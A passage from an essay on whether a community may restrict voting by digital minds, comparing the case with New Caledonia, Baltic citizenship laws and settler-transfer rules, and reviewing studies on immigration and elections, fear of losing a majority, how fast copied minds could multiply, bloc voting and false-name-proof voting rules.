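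By late August another pro-independence party, the UPM, considered the Bougival agreement dead, according to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026). As of 25 November 2026, talks were suspended until after the French presidential term ends in 2027. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) reports that the overseas minister accepted the pause but still expected changes to the law that governs the territory's institutions. The voting restriction was meant to last until a final vote, but it remains in place after three such votes.

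### Citizenship in Estonia and Latvia

The Soviet Union annexed Estonia and Latvia in 1940, lost them to Germany and retook them in 1944. It deported tens of thousands of their people and brought in workers and soldiers, most of them Russian speakers. Ethnic Estonians fell from 88% of Estonia's population in 1934 to about 62% in 1989, and ethnic Latvians fell from about 76% of Latvia's in 1935 to 52% in 1989.

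When Estonia and Latvia regained independence in 1991, both governments maintained that Soviet rule had been an illegal occupation and that their pre-war states had never ceased to exist. They therefore recognised anyone who had been a citizen in 1940 as still a citizen, along with their descendants, whatever their ethnic group. Soviet-era arrivals had to apply for naturalisation, and so did their children, even those born in the country. This left roughly a third of the residents of each country without its citizenship. No ethnic Russians won seats in Estonia's 1992 parliamentary election.

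Supporters of these laws worried about Moscow's influence as well as about numbers. Russian troops stayed in both countries until 1994, and many people feared that a large Soviet-era electorate would move the new democracies back towards Moscow. But most of the arrivals had moved within what they took to be a single country, and many had voted for independence in the referendums of March 1991, which were open to every adult resident. Both governments then excluded these people from the first national elections after independence.

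Lithuania offered citizenship to nearly all its residents and remained independent. That decision was easier because ethnic Lithuanians still made up about 80% of the population, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if Latvia had done the same.

Latvia had no general naturalisation procedure until 1994. That year its parliament passed a law with a quota that would have admitted only a tiny number of new citizens each year. The quota would have limited how fast the electorate could grow, much like the gradual change that Miller's argument seems to support. European institutions objected, the president sent the law back, and parliament removed the quota. Latvia instead let people apply in stages, according to their age and birthplace, until voters abolished the stages in a 1998 referendum. European and UN bodies largely accepted that Latvia and Estonia could restore their pre-war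 citizenry, but kept pressing them to make naturalisation easier, especially for children and the elderly.

Estonia has given citizenship automatically to children born to stateless residents since 2016, and Latvia has done much the same since 2020. People without any citizenship have fallen to about 4% of Estonia's population and non-citizens to about 9% of Latvia's, though much of the fall is due to deaths, emigration and people taking Russian citizenship. Estonia had let non-citizens with permanent residence vote in local elections since the 1990s, which Latvia never did. In March 2025, in response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Estonian parliament amended the constitution to take this vote away from Russian and Belarusian citizens. Stateless residents also lost it, after that October's local elections.

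Taking away local votes is harder to justify than Estonia's original citizenship laws. Many of the residents who lost the vote had voted in local elections for three decades without endangering Estonian democracy. The government had security reasons for distrusting Russia, but it judged its residents by their passports.

### The ban on transferring settlers

Article 49(6) of the Fourth Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects civilians in wartime, forbids an occupying power to deport or transfer part of its own civilian population into the territory it occupies. The drafters had in mind states that had colonised conquered land during the Second World War. Critics condemn Morocco's settlement of Western Sahara, among other policies, under this rule.

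Article 49(6) of the Fourth Geneva Convention bars an occupying power from transferring its own civilians into the territory it occupies. In a 2004 advisory opinion on the Palestinian territories, the International Court of Justice read the article as covering measures that organise or encourage settlement, as well as forced transfers. The rule applies regardless of whether or how settlers vote, so it protects an occupied people before settlers outnumber them.

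The duty falls on the occupying state, not on the families who move. Article 49(6) does not say whether settlers may vote, whether they may stay, or what becomes of their children. Enforcing the duty can still burden settlers heavily, and it is much easier before anyone has moved. In a 2024 opinion, the same court concluded that Israel must evacuate its settlers from the occupied Palestinian territory, which would uproot people who had lived there for decades.

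A similar rule for digital minds could forbid a company from making copies to win an election, and fine it for doing so, without declaring the copies unfit to vote. The comparison doesn't extend to everyone who creates digital minds. An occupier has no right to populate the land it holds, but Shriya and Alaleh, the AI couple who create a child together, may have a strong claim to have one.

### Which conditions a community facing digital minds could meet

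France could cite a colonial past, a future vote on independence, a rule meant to be temporary, and a fairly small excluded group that could still vote in other elections. A community that wanted to exclude digital voters could meet some of these conditions much more easily than others.

Colonial history will rarely justify limits on digital voters. A small country might reasonably compare itself to New Caledonia if a foreign government or company were filling its electoral roll with copies. But most human communities have never been ruled by digital minds, and for now humans hold power over them. Emma, whose company keeps her from developing political views, is in a weaker position than the voters who would exclude her. The Kanak could fairly ask for protection against large numbers of digital voters because of what France did to them, but a rich country could not give that reason.

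The imagined state could arrange its own act of self-determination by holding a single referendum, open only to existing voters, on whether to admit digital minds as citizens. This would somewhat resemble the 1998 ballot in New Caledonia. However, the UN Committee approved rules that measured people's ties to the place, and by its reasoning a digital mind that had lived and worked in the state for twenty years would have a good claim to be among the people "concerned". The fairest time to hold a vote that excluded all digital minds would be early, before any had lived there long.

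It would also need to set an end date and keep to it. New Caledonia's signatories tied their restriction to a political process. When the process stalled, the restriction stayed and shut out more people each year. A rule that lapsed on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed it would be safer, though the voters who benefit from the exclusion would still decide whether to renew it.

Proportionality is the biggest problem for the outvoting argument. The UN Committee judged a rule that excluded about one voter in thirteen. The company's copies would be one voter in five, and a fast-growing digital population could soon be most of the people living under the state's laws. As the number of digital minds grows, the present members have more to fear from their votes, but excluding them also becomes less like anything these bodies have approved. Excluded residents of New Caledonia could also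 still vote for the president of France and for their local mayor, whereas a digital mind excluded from voting in the only state it belongs to would have no vote anywhere.

The American cases also require a community to try narrower measures first, a demand it could meet more easily. *Dunn* suggests looking for and punishing actual fraud before making every newcomer wait to vote.

The people in these cases were all human beings who had already arrived, so the rulings bear on limiting the vote and offer little guidance on preventing a mind from being made. They also don't settle whether a limit on the vote is just, because a court decides what a constitution or treaty permits. Six years before *Carrington*, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a literacy test for voters in North Carolina, at a time when Southern officials were using such tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

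## What studies have measured about newcomers, elections and fear of losing a majority

Tennessee warned the Supreme Court that newcomers could dominate local elections, but gave no specific evidence that anyone had moved there to sway a vote. Economists have since estimated how immigration changes election results, and psychologists have tested how people react to the news that their group will soon be a minority. The economists' estimates are evidence about premise 4, the claim that the present members would lose control. The psychologists' experiments can show at most that people fear losing control, which they may do even when they aren't about to lose it.

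### Immigration and votes in American counties

Many American commentators assume that immigration helps the Democrats, because immigrants become citizens and then vote for them. James Gimpel made this case in a 2014 paper for the Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration. *The Political Impact of Immigration* (Mayda, Peri and Steingress, 2022) tested this claim against the Republican share of the vote in US counties in House, Senate and presidential elections from 1990 to 2016.

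Immigrants may choose places with growing economies, where voters' opinions are changing anyway, so simply comparing counties that have many immigrants with counties that have few would be misleading. Mayda and colleagues therefore followed each county over time and relied on the fact that immigrants tend to settle near earlier arrivals from the same country. For example, when Filipino immigration to the United States as a whole rises, a county that had many Filipinos in 1980 should receive more of the new arrivals, whatever is happening to its economy. They used the 1980 settlement pattern to predict each county's later immigrant share, then measured how votes changed with the prediction. They found no sign that the predicted changes followed economic or demographic trends from before 1990. The method could still go wrong if whatever attracted immigrants to a county before 1980 kept changing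 its politics for decades.

The effect on votes depended on the immigrants' education. In *Immigration politics* (2022), an interview published by the American Economic Association, Mayda said that when low-skilled immigrants' share of the population rose by one percentage point, the Republican vote share rose by more than four points, while the same increase in high-skilled immigrants lowered it by about one and a half points. Mayda and colleagues count immigrants as high-skilled if they finished high school. An earlier version of the work, which the Cato Institute published in summary, drew the line at college and found the same pattern.

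Republicans lost votes in the average county because most of the growth was in high-skilled immigration. On Mayda's figures, though, they lose votes only where new high-skilled immigrants outnumber new low-skilled ones by nearly three to one, so immigration could help them where the ratio is lower. She and her co-authors calculated that if both groups had grown half as fast after 1990, the Democrats would have carried seven more states in the 2016 presidential election, including Pennsylvania, Florida and Texas. This simple calculation assumes that the candidates would have campaigned the same way with far fewer immigrants in the country, which is hard to believe of 2016.

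Most of the effect seems to have come from existing citizens changing how they voted. Republicans did worse where high-skilled immigrants arrived and better where low-skilled immigrants did, whether or not the immigrants had become citizens. Non-citizens can't vote in federal elections, so if new citizens' own votes had caused the effect, naturalised immigrants should have had a much larger effect than non-citizens. The immigrants' race and country of origin also made no difference.

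Mayda and colleagues think existing voters were responding to how they believed immigrants would affect their wages, taxes and culture. Low-skilled immigration pushed votes towards the Republicans most strongly in rural counties, counties with less educated existing residents, and counties with high public spending. The voters' beliefs may have been wrong, as Mayda notes that several studies find no evidence that immigrants harm native workers in the labour market.

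County totals don't show whether particular residents switched parties, stayed home or moved away, so the evidence about whose votes changed is less direct than the evidence that results changed. But if Mayda and colleagues are right, most of what happened in these counties was not a loss of self-government, because citizens who vote Republican in response to immigrants living nearby have not been outvoted by them.

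This is only partly reassuring about digital minds. New citizens' votes mattered little in these elections partly because there were never many new citizens at once, and partly because they did not all vote the same way. If newcomers make up a share *s* of the voters, and a fraction *p* of them support a candidate whom a fraction *q* of the existing voters support, their votes change the candidate's share by *s*(*p* − *q*). For example, if new citizens are 2% of voters, and 65% of them support a candidate whom half of the existing voters support, they add 0.3 percentage points to the candidate's share. In the imagined state, the company's copies are 20% of voters, and nearly all of them support a candidate whom about 46% of humans support, so they add almost 11 points.

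### Backlash before newcomers can vote

Several studies of European countries have found that immigration increased the vote for right-wing parties that oppose it. Mayda and colleagues think this is consistent with their American results, because both immigrants and local workers in those countries were less skilled on average than their counterparts in the United States. Alesina and Tabellini (2024), in *The Political Effects of Immigration*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that immigrants "often, but not always" trigger a backlash, in which existing residents give more support to anti-immigrant parties and less to redistribution and diversity. They cite the media, false beliefs about immigrants, and the conditions under which people meet newcomers as reasons the reaction varies.

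Two studies of refugees show how much the effect of newcomers on voting can vary. Christian Dustmann, Kristine Vasiljeva and Anna Piil Damm used a Danish policy that had spread refugees across municipalities more or less at random. Outside the most urban areas, municipalities that received more refugees moved towards anti-immigration parties. Andreas Steinmayr studied Austria in 2015, when large numbers of refugees were crossing the country. He found that support for the far right rose in places refugees passed through, but places that housed refugees for longer gave the far right less support than they otherwise would have.

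Alesina, Armando Miano and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed people in six countries and found that respondents in every one greatly overestimated the number of immigrants. Respondents also thought immigrants were poorer and less educated than they really were. People will probably be no better at estimating the number of digital minds, which nobody can see and experts do not know how to count.

In most of these cases, residents reacted to the newcomers' presence by electing politicians who opposed them, and the newcomers could not vote in response. Something similar could happen to digital minds, so a study that finds a strong electoral reaction to newcomers may be a reason to worry about the newcomers as well as the residents. Emma, who has no vote and whose company discourages her from having political views, would find it hard to defend herself.

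### Israel in the 1990s

American immigrants usually wait years before they can vote, so it is hard to learn from them what a sudden wave of new voters would do. Israel is a better test because it admits Jews and many of their relatives without a numerical limit and makes them citizens almost immediately. When the Soviet Union relaxed its restrictions on emigration and then collapsed, the resulting immigration increased Israel's population by 20% in the 1990s.

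Powell, Clark and Nowrasteh (2017), in *Does mass immigration destroy institutions?*, tested the idea that people from badly governed countries bring habits and beliefs that damage the institutions of the country they join. They treated the migration from the Soviet Union to Israel as a natural experiment, because events in the Soviet Union, rather than conditions in Israel, set it off. They compared Israel with a "synthetic" Israel, a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to resemble the real one before the immigrants came. They found that Israel's political institutions did not change and that its economic institutions improved substantially, probably by more than they would have without the immigrants.

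"Improved" here means that Israel scored higher for economic freedom (roughly, lower taxes, freer trade and less state control), which not everyone would call an improvement. Powell and colleagues think the immigrants had this effect mainly by taking part in politics. If so, newcomers' votes did change policy, and an Israeli who preferred the older, more socialist economy could complain of the kind of discontinuity that worries Miller. But the country still had free elections, so that Israeli could go on arguing and voting for the old policies.

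One country's experience can't show how much the immigrants contributed. Israel had begun a major economic reform in 1985, and much else changed in the 1990s, including the growth of its technology industry. In Cato Unbound, an online magazine that hosts debates, Peter Skerry doubted that we can learn much about the United States from Israel, because immigration to the United States has continued for decades instead of coming in one large wave. Another critic, Eric Kaufmann, argued there that a country should admit immigrants no faster than they can assimilate, because ethnic loyalties come to dominate political parties in very fragmented societies.

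The immigrants' voting record matters at least as much to the outvoting argument as the quality of the institutions. Soviet immigrants helped to remove the government in three elections in a row. They helped Labour win in 1992, then mostly backed Benjamin Netanyahu of Likud in 1996 and his Labour opponent, Ehud Barak, in 1999. A party led by the former Soviet dissident Natan Sharansky won seven of the 120 seats in parliament in 1996, largely with their votes. By 2003 it had fallen to two seats and merged into Likud, although another party with a mainly Russian-speaking base, Yisrael Beiteinu, has lasted longer. So the immigrants swung elections, sometimes as something like a bloc, but no party could rely on them for long.

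Israel chose to admit these newcomers, partly to keep a Jewish majority. Its Arab citizens had more reason to feel outnumbered, since their share of the electorate fell and the law that admits Jews does not admit the Palestinians who fled or were driven out in 1948, or their descendants. A measure of national institutions won't detect that kind of loss.

Immigration to Israel was also much slower than copying could be. The company in the imagined state adds 25% to the electorate in about two months. Israel took ten years to add 20% to its population and held three national elections in that time, which gave parties several chances to find out what the immigrants wanted.

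### What people do when they expect to become a minority

*On the Precipice of a "Majority-Minority" America* (Craig and Richeson, 2014) reports the best-known experiments on fear of losing a majority. The US Census Bureau had projected that racial minorities would outnumber white Americans by 2042. In one experiment, 415 white Americans from a nationally representative sample read either about this projection or about people moving around more within the United States. Those who read about the projection gave more conservative answers to policy questions. The questions covered immigration and affirmative action, but also defence spending and health care, which have much less to do with race.

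The effect was small. After allowing for age, gender and education, which article people read accounted for about 4% of the variation in their answers. Readers of the projection also agreed more strongly that gains for minorities would reduce white Americans' status, scoring 5.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.77 for the others.

Craig and Richeson also found an accidental experiment in a 2001 survey by the Pew Research Center. Pew had asked some respondents whether they had heard that white people were no longer a majority in California, and others about a different population trend. Among 369 white independents, the odds of leaning Republican were about 1.65 times as high for those who got the California question. In the western states the odds were three times as high, though only 77 of the respondents lived there.

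Two smaller online experiments were designed to find out what was bothering people. The final samples had 170 and 188 people, most of them men. Some participants read the projection followed by a reassuring paragraph saying that the relative status of racial groups would probably stay the same and that white Americans would continue to have higher average incomes and wealth. These participants were no more conservative than people who had not read about the projection.

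The reassuring paragraph removed the effect by promising white Americans that they would stay richer than everybody else. It did not promise that they would keep control of elections. At least some of the fear therefore seems to have been about losing an advantage, which a community has no right to protect by keeping other people from voting. This makes it harder to treat the fear as a concern about self-government.

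### Corrections and failed replications

The original results are also less certain than their fame suggests. Craig and Richeson (2015) corrected a companion paper on racial attitudes, which used the same national survey, after L. J. Zigerell pointed out an error. Their software had mishandled the survey weights, which made the results look more certain than they were. In the corrected analysis, people who had read the projection still felt cooler towards Asian Americans, but the differences for Black and Hispanic Americans were no longer statistically significant. They also corrected the paper on political views in a separate *Corrigendum* (2015).

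McCarthy, in *Information about Whites Becoming the Demographic Minority*, reanalysed the survey with a different statistical model and found that the effect on policy views was of borderline significance (p = 0.054). She repeated the experiment in 2021 with the same materials and 891 white Americans, more than twice as many as in the original. As before, people who read the projection said that white Americans' status was under threat, but they were no more conservative than the other participants. They were also slightly more positive about the direction of American society.

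McCarthy tested stronger messages. In one experiment, 368 people either read nothing or read that the change could threaten white Americans' political and social status. In another, 274 people either watched no video or watched a news clip about the shrinking white share of the population. Neither message made people more conservative, and those who saw the clip were slightly less likely to say they would vote Republican. A further experiment with 822 people included a timed word-sorting task meant to pick up attitudes that people might hide in a survey, and it found no effect on those attitudes either.

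She suspects that the news had become old. If most white Americans have already heard that they will be a minority, or think they already are one, another paragraph about it won't change much. The original effect may also have been smaller than it looked. As McCarthy notes, Stewart and Willer ran a series of experiments during the 2016 campaign to test whether similar information increased white support for Donald Trump. The first, in January, found that it did, but four later ones found no effect.

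A larger study, *Validating Whites' Reactions to the "Racial Shift"* by Engelhardt, Huffman and Oelerich, separated the loss of a majority in the population from the loss of a majority at the polls. It surveyed 2,100 white Americans in July 2024. Each read an article about racial change in the population, among future voters in presidential elections, or in film and television, or else an article about people moving around. All three articles on racial change strengthened readers' belief that white Americans were losing status, by about 0.3 standard deviations, but none made readers more conservative on policy or colder towards minorities.

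The one exception concerned votes. People who read about the future electorate became a little more willing, by about 0.19 standard deviations, to take political action against minorities, such as displaying a sign for a candidate who had insulted immigrants. Engelhardt and colleagues tested many outcomes, so one positive result could be luck. Still, research on the fear of being outvoted, rather than on a general dislike of change, should probably start with this result.

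The experiments suggest that news of this kind reliably makes white Americans think their group is losing status, but does not reliably change their politics, at least not any more. But reading a paragraph about a change is a poor substitute for living through it. In an experiment that Ryan Enos published in 2014, pairs of Spanish speakers waited for commuter trains every day at stations in mostly white suburbs of Boston. Within days, the regular passengers had become more hostile to immigration. Some of that hostility seemed to fade as they got used to the newcomers.

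None of these experiments tests whether white Americans are right to expect to be outvoted. The projection counts Black, Hispanic, Asian and other Americans together, though they do not vote as a bloc. The sociologist Richard Alba has argued that it also misleads people by counting most children of mixed marriages as minorities, when many of them live much like their white relatives. A projection that digital minds will outnumber humans by some date would have the same weakness, because it would count together minds that might have no political views in common.

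### Public opinion about rights for AI systems

The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, which Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues ran in the United States in 2021 and 2023, is one of the most detailed surveys of how people feel about digital minds. In 2023, 38% of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as pleasure and pain, but 69% supported a ban on developing it. One in five thought some AI systems were already sentient.

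A person can consistently want nobody to create sentient AI and want the law to protect any that exists. The 69% don't necessarily all support the outvoting argument. Some may worry that sentient AI would suffer, or worry about their jobs or safety, and others may just find the idea repellent.

In an earlier survey, in 2020, Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 internet users about 11 rights that future AI systems and robots might have. Most respondents opposed most of these rights but favoured protection from cruel treatment. They became more positive after reading about other non-humans that have legal rights, or corrections of common myths about giving rights to AI systems and robots, which suggests that few held firm opinions.

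In a survey of 439 people published in 2022, Maartje de Graaf, Frank Hindriks and Koen Hindriks found that respondents were more willing to let robots have access to energy and software updates than to let them vote or own property. This fits the outvoting argument, but it fits several other views equally well. Someone who thinks no robot could be a person would also refuse it a vote, even if only one robot existed.

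A 2025 study by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues compared the views of 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers. In both groups, more people supported than opposed welfare protections for AI systems with subjective experience, but the support was much weaker than for protecting animals or the environment. Both groups were divided about whether anyone should create such systems and what rights they should have.

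A researcher could use Craig and Richeson's method to test whether fear of being outvoted makes people more likely to support limits on digital minds. Half the respondents would read that copied minds could soon outnumber human voters, and the other half would read a neutral passage about computers. If the first group then gave more support to a ban, the fear would be real and would affect what people wanted from the law. That result would not be evidence that copies were going to outvote anyone, which depends on how many minds there are and how they would vote.

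### Where copies might not behave like immigrants

Immigrants differ among themselves. The Soviet immigrants in Israel included engineers and pensioners, and religious and secular people, so several parties could compete for them. The company's copies begin with the same memories and opinions, so there is no group among them that already dislikes the company and might support a rival candidate. But an argument that persuaded one copy might persuade nearly all of them, so unless the company had fixed their loyalties, they could desert it much faster than any human group.

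Immigrants also pick up some of the politics of the place they join, and there is good evidence that citizenship itself helps them do so. Some Swiss towns used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Giuseppe Pietrantuono compared applicants who had narrowly won these votes with those who had narrowly lost, since luck was the main difference between them. Years later, the winners knew more about Swiss politics and participated in it more.

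If digital minds learned from experience in the same way, a long wait for citizenship could slow the adjustment it was meant to allow. Giving humans time to adjust would be a better reason for a delay. But the Swiss result may not apply to a mind whose maker has fixed its opinions. Such a mind might learn local politics in detail and use that knowledge to serve the company that made it more effectively.

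It is also unclear how existing voters would react to digital minds. In Mayda's results, educated immigrants moved voters towards the party friendlier to immigration, apparently because people expected to benefit from them. Digital minds might also be highly skilled and make many services cheaper. But a lawyer may see a mind that can do legal work, and that its owner can copy a thousand times, more as a competitor than as a benefit. A backlash could then begin among educated people in cities, who have so far been among the least hostile to immigration.

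Contact with digital minds would also differ from contact with refugees. In Austria, people seem to have become less hostile when refugees stayed long enough for residents to get to know them. Many people might never knowingly meet a digital mind that worked in a data centre. Shiller expects many digital minds to be virtual friends, so other people might talk to one every evening. These conversations could reduce prejudice, but they would also give the company that owns the friend a way to influence how people vote, even if digital minds couldn't vote themselves.

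The record of human immigrants is a reasonable first guide to how the second million digital minds, with their varied views, would vote. They might well divide between parties and change sides, as the Soviet immigrants did. The record is a poor guide to the company's million copies, because none of the groups in these studies started out with identical opinions that somebody had chosen to win an election.

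## What arithmetic and voting theory show about copied voters

Past elections are a poor guide to copied voters, but calculation can show how quickly copying could produce the majority predicted in premise 3 and how large a voting bloc must be to choose the winner.

### How quickly copies could become a majority

About 174 million people were registered to vote in the 2024 US presidential election, and 154 million voted, according to survey figures in the Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025). The Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025) gives 211 million active registrations and 158 million voters.

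Suppose a thousand digital minds can vote, and each of them and each of their copies makes one new copy a month. After *n* months there are 1,000 × 2ⁿ minds. There are 131 million after 17 months and 262 million after 18, and the second number is larger than either count of registered voters. If they copy themselves once a year instead, the same 18 doublings take 18 years, which is how long a human baby takes to reach voting age.

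The starting number matters much less than the growth rate. Compared with starting from a thousand minds, starting from one adds only about ten doublings, and starting from a million removes about ten.

| Digital minds at the start | Doubling time | Time to pass 174 million | Time with a seven-year wait to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One month | 18 months | 8½ years |
| 1,000 | One year | 18 years | 25 years |
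| 1 million | One month | 8 months | 7 years 8 months |
| 1 million | One year | 8 years | 15 years |

Schwitzgebel considers letting each AI person split only once a year. This would stop a wealthy AI person from making a million duplicates before a November election, because one mind and its duplicates, each splitting once a year, would need 20 years to reach that number. But the cap does much less to slow a population that is already large. A million digital minds splitting once each would add another million voters in a year.

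Humans would have little warning before being outvoted. If digital minds double every year and the number of human voters stays the same, digital minds could grow from 6% of the electorate at one presidential election to half at the next, four years later, and to two-thirds a year after that. Many constitutions require a two-thirds vote for amendments, but at this rate that would protect humans for only one year longer than simple majority rule.

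### What a waiting period changes

If digital minds have to wait seven years to vote, only those that existed seven years ago can vote today. The wait therefore just postpones a digital majority by seven years, however fast the minds multiply.

The wait does let a legislature forecast the number of new digital voters well, because it can count the minds who will qualify. But most digital minds would still be waiting. A population that doubles every year grows 128-fold in seven years, so by the time there were as many eligible digital voters as humans, the digital minds still waiting would outnumber those voters 127 to 1.

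Waiting periods work better against a plot to win one election. The company in the imagined state had to run its copies for only about two months. With a seven-year wait, it would have to run them for about forty times as long, and some copies might change their minds before they could vote.

However, the company might be able to slow the copies down. Schwitzgebel asks how many votes an AI person should have if it runs at a tenth or a hundredth of human speed, or can pause whenever it likes. At a hundredth of human speed, seven years would feel like 26 days and use roughly a hundredth of the computing. The company could wait cheaply, and its copies would vote with their opinions almost unchanged.

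If the wait were measured in experienced time instead, copies could get through it sooner by running faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, and at a thousand times human speed a mind would experience seven years in under three days. A law could require seven years of both calendar time and experienced time, but a mind that ran at a tenth of human speed for innocent reasons would then have to wait seventy calendar years.

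### Hardware limits and expert forecasts

A population of copied minds could not double every month for long. Monthly doubling would multiply it by 4,096 in a year, so copies would soon fill the available hardware. After that, the population could grow only as fast as companies added chips or reduced the computing power each mind needs. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the total had roughly tripled that year. A stock of chips that triples every year doubles in less than eight months, so hardware growth at that pace would leave room for the population to double every year but not to keep doubling every month.

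The number of minds that present hardware could run is much harder to estimate. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. It compared the amount of text that models process with the amount a person reads, thinks and writes in a working day. If each worker instead needs as much computing power as some researchers attribute to a human brain, the number falls to about 100,000.

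Scaling both figures up to the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 gives about 290 million or about 4 million digital workers. If every chip ran digital voters, which nobody expects, they might outnumber the 174 million registered American voters or amount to about 2% of them. At 2025's rate of growth, the lower figure would pass 174 million in less than four years, but Epoch AI warns that this growth may not last because companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI hardware. A digital worker is also just a quantity of work, and there may be nobody with a claim to vote doing it.

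Hardware limits also affect who can make copies. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. While ownership stays this concentrated, a large population of digital minds would mostly run on machines owned by a few companies. Scarce hardware may therefore slow a sincere new majority more than it slows a sponsor, who might already own the machines.

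In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts how quickly digital minds might multiply if the first one were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The experts' median estimates were that all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of 1,000 humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. Welfare capacity means how much a being can gain or lose in ways that matter morally. Each step is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, so the medians imply a doubling about every five weeks between years one and two, and every six months between years five and ten.

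These figures don't translate directly into numbers of voters. One digital mind with the welfare capacity of a thousand humans would still be one mind, although most participants doubted that such minds would make up much of the total in the first decade. The average answers were also far higher than the medians, because a few participants expected growth to take centuries. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The assumption about 2040 also matters, because if somebody builds a digital mind that soon, digital minds are probably fairly easy to build.

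Participants also expected public opinion to change more slowly than the number of digital minds. Their median guess was that ten years after the first digital mind, 30% of citizens would favour giving digital minds civil rights. If so, there might already be billions of digital minds before any country let them vote. The electorate would then change all at once when the law did, rather than doubling each year as in the table, and a limit on copying that began that day would be too late to prevent it.

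### How small a bloc can decide an election

If a million people each choose between two candidates by tossing a coin, each vote shifts the margin by one in either direction, and most of these shifts cancel out. The standard deviation of the margin, a measure of how far it typically is from zero, is the square root of the number of voters, or 1,000 votes.

If 2,000 copies of one mind join the electorate and all vote for the same candidate, that candidate loses only if the coin-tossers favor the opponent by more than 2,000 votes. That margin is two standard deviations and occurs about 2% of the time. The copies' candidate therefore wins about 98% of elections, although the copies cast 0.2% of the votes.

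The humans' influence falls by far more than their share of the vote. Before the copies arrive, one extra vote has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of breaking a tie. Afterwards, the chance is about 1 in 9,300. It would hardly have changed if the 2,000 copies had also tossed coins instead of all voting the same way.

Real electorates are much harder to swing, because voters don't decide independently. A recession or a scandal pushes many of them in the same direction, so their shifts don't cancel out. Suppose a candidate's average support varies between elections with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Among a million voters, two points is 20,000 people, and each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the margin's standard deviation is about 40,000. The bloc of 2,000 wins only about 52% of the time, and it would take about 80,000 copies to win 98% of the time.

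A sponsor whose candidate is unpopular needs even more copies. If the company in the imagined state had expected its candidate's 300,000-vote deficit among four million humans, give or take the same two points of support, it would have needed about 620,000 copies for a 98% chance of winning. Those copies would have been 13% of the enlarged electorate. The company made a million copies, which was more than it needed but not unreasonably more.

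The effect of copied voters also depends on where they vote. A million copies would have made up less than 1% of voters in the 2024 US presidential election. But presidential elections are decided state by state, and in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If the law counted digital minds as residents of the state where their servers were, a sponsor could put copies wherever the race was closest.

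Blocs weaken as their members come to disagree. If a quarter of the copies turn against the company's candidate, their votes cancel out another quarter, and the bloc has half its original effect. A rival company could also cancel the bloc's votes by making an equal number of copies that vote for the other side. Human voters would then decide the result again, at least until one company bought more computers to run more copies.

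### Voting rules that resist false names

Since a small bloc can have so much influence, a voting rule that gave nobody a reason to create extra voters would help. Computer scientists have looked for one because of online polls, where one person can vote from several e-mail addresses. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of a worldwide contest to choose the "New Seven Wonders of the World", whose organisers sold extra votes.

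A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under more than one identity. Majority rule fails this test. If one person prefers A and two prefer B, the person who prefers A can open two more accounts and win by three votes to two.

For a choice between two options, a simple rule removes any benefit from voting more than once. If all the votes are for one option, it wins, and otherwise a fair coin decides. A lone supporter of A can force a coin toss by voting once, but gains nothing by voting again. This is a terrible way to run an election, because a single dissenter among four million voters is enough to leave the result to a coin toss.

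Unfortunately, *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) proves that no other rule responds better to voters if it must be false-name-proof, treat both options alike and never make anyone regret voting. With more than two options, the best rule picks two at random and applies the two-option rule to them.

Suppose there are two options, A and B, with one vote each. A voting rule that treats them alike must give each an even chance of winning. If a second vote for A improved its chances, A's first supporter could gain by casting that vote under a false name. If it reduced A's chances, an honest second supporter would do better not to vote. A rule that avoids both problems must therefore keep the chances even however many votes are added for A, so A would still win only half the time with a lead of 100 votes to one.

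Conitzer's definition covers people who cast any combination of extra votes. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, require only that nobody gain by casting the same vote repeatedly, which is closer to what a newly copied mind would do. They still found that if voters may rank the options in any order, no rule without an element of chance can meet this weaker requirement, treat the options alike and never reward staying at home.

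A community could stop treating the options alike and keep its existing laws unless every voter wanted a change. Copies could then never outvote anyone, but a single human could block any reform.

### When extra votes cost money

*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) gets a much better result by assuming that extra identities cost something. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a voter and each extra vote costs *c*. When both options have some support, the leading option wins under the paper's best rule with probability ½ + *c* × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises a side's chance of winning by at most *c*, so nobody gains by paying for one.

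In the imagined state, suppose the tax cut is worth $1 billion to the company, and each copy costs $1,000 to make and run until polling day. Then *c* is one in a million. The opposing candidate leads by 300,000 among humans, and so wins with a probability of 0.8. Each copy would raise the chances of the company's candidate by one in a million, which is worth $1,000 to the company. That only equals the cost of the copy, so the company has no reason to make any.

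With this protection, the candidate most humans voted against still wins one time in five, and a larger prize makes that more likely. If the tax cut were worth $10 billion, the rule would have to set *c* ten times lower, and the humans' preferred candidate would win just 53% of the time. Wagman and Conitzer prove that if *c* stays the same, the chance that their rule picks the majority's choice approaches certainty as the electorate grows. But in an electorate of ordinary size, the result is close to a coin toss when an extra vote costs very little compared with the prize.

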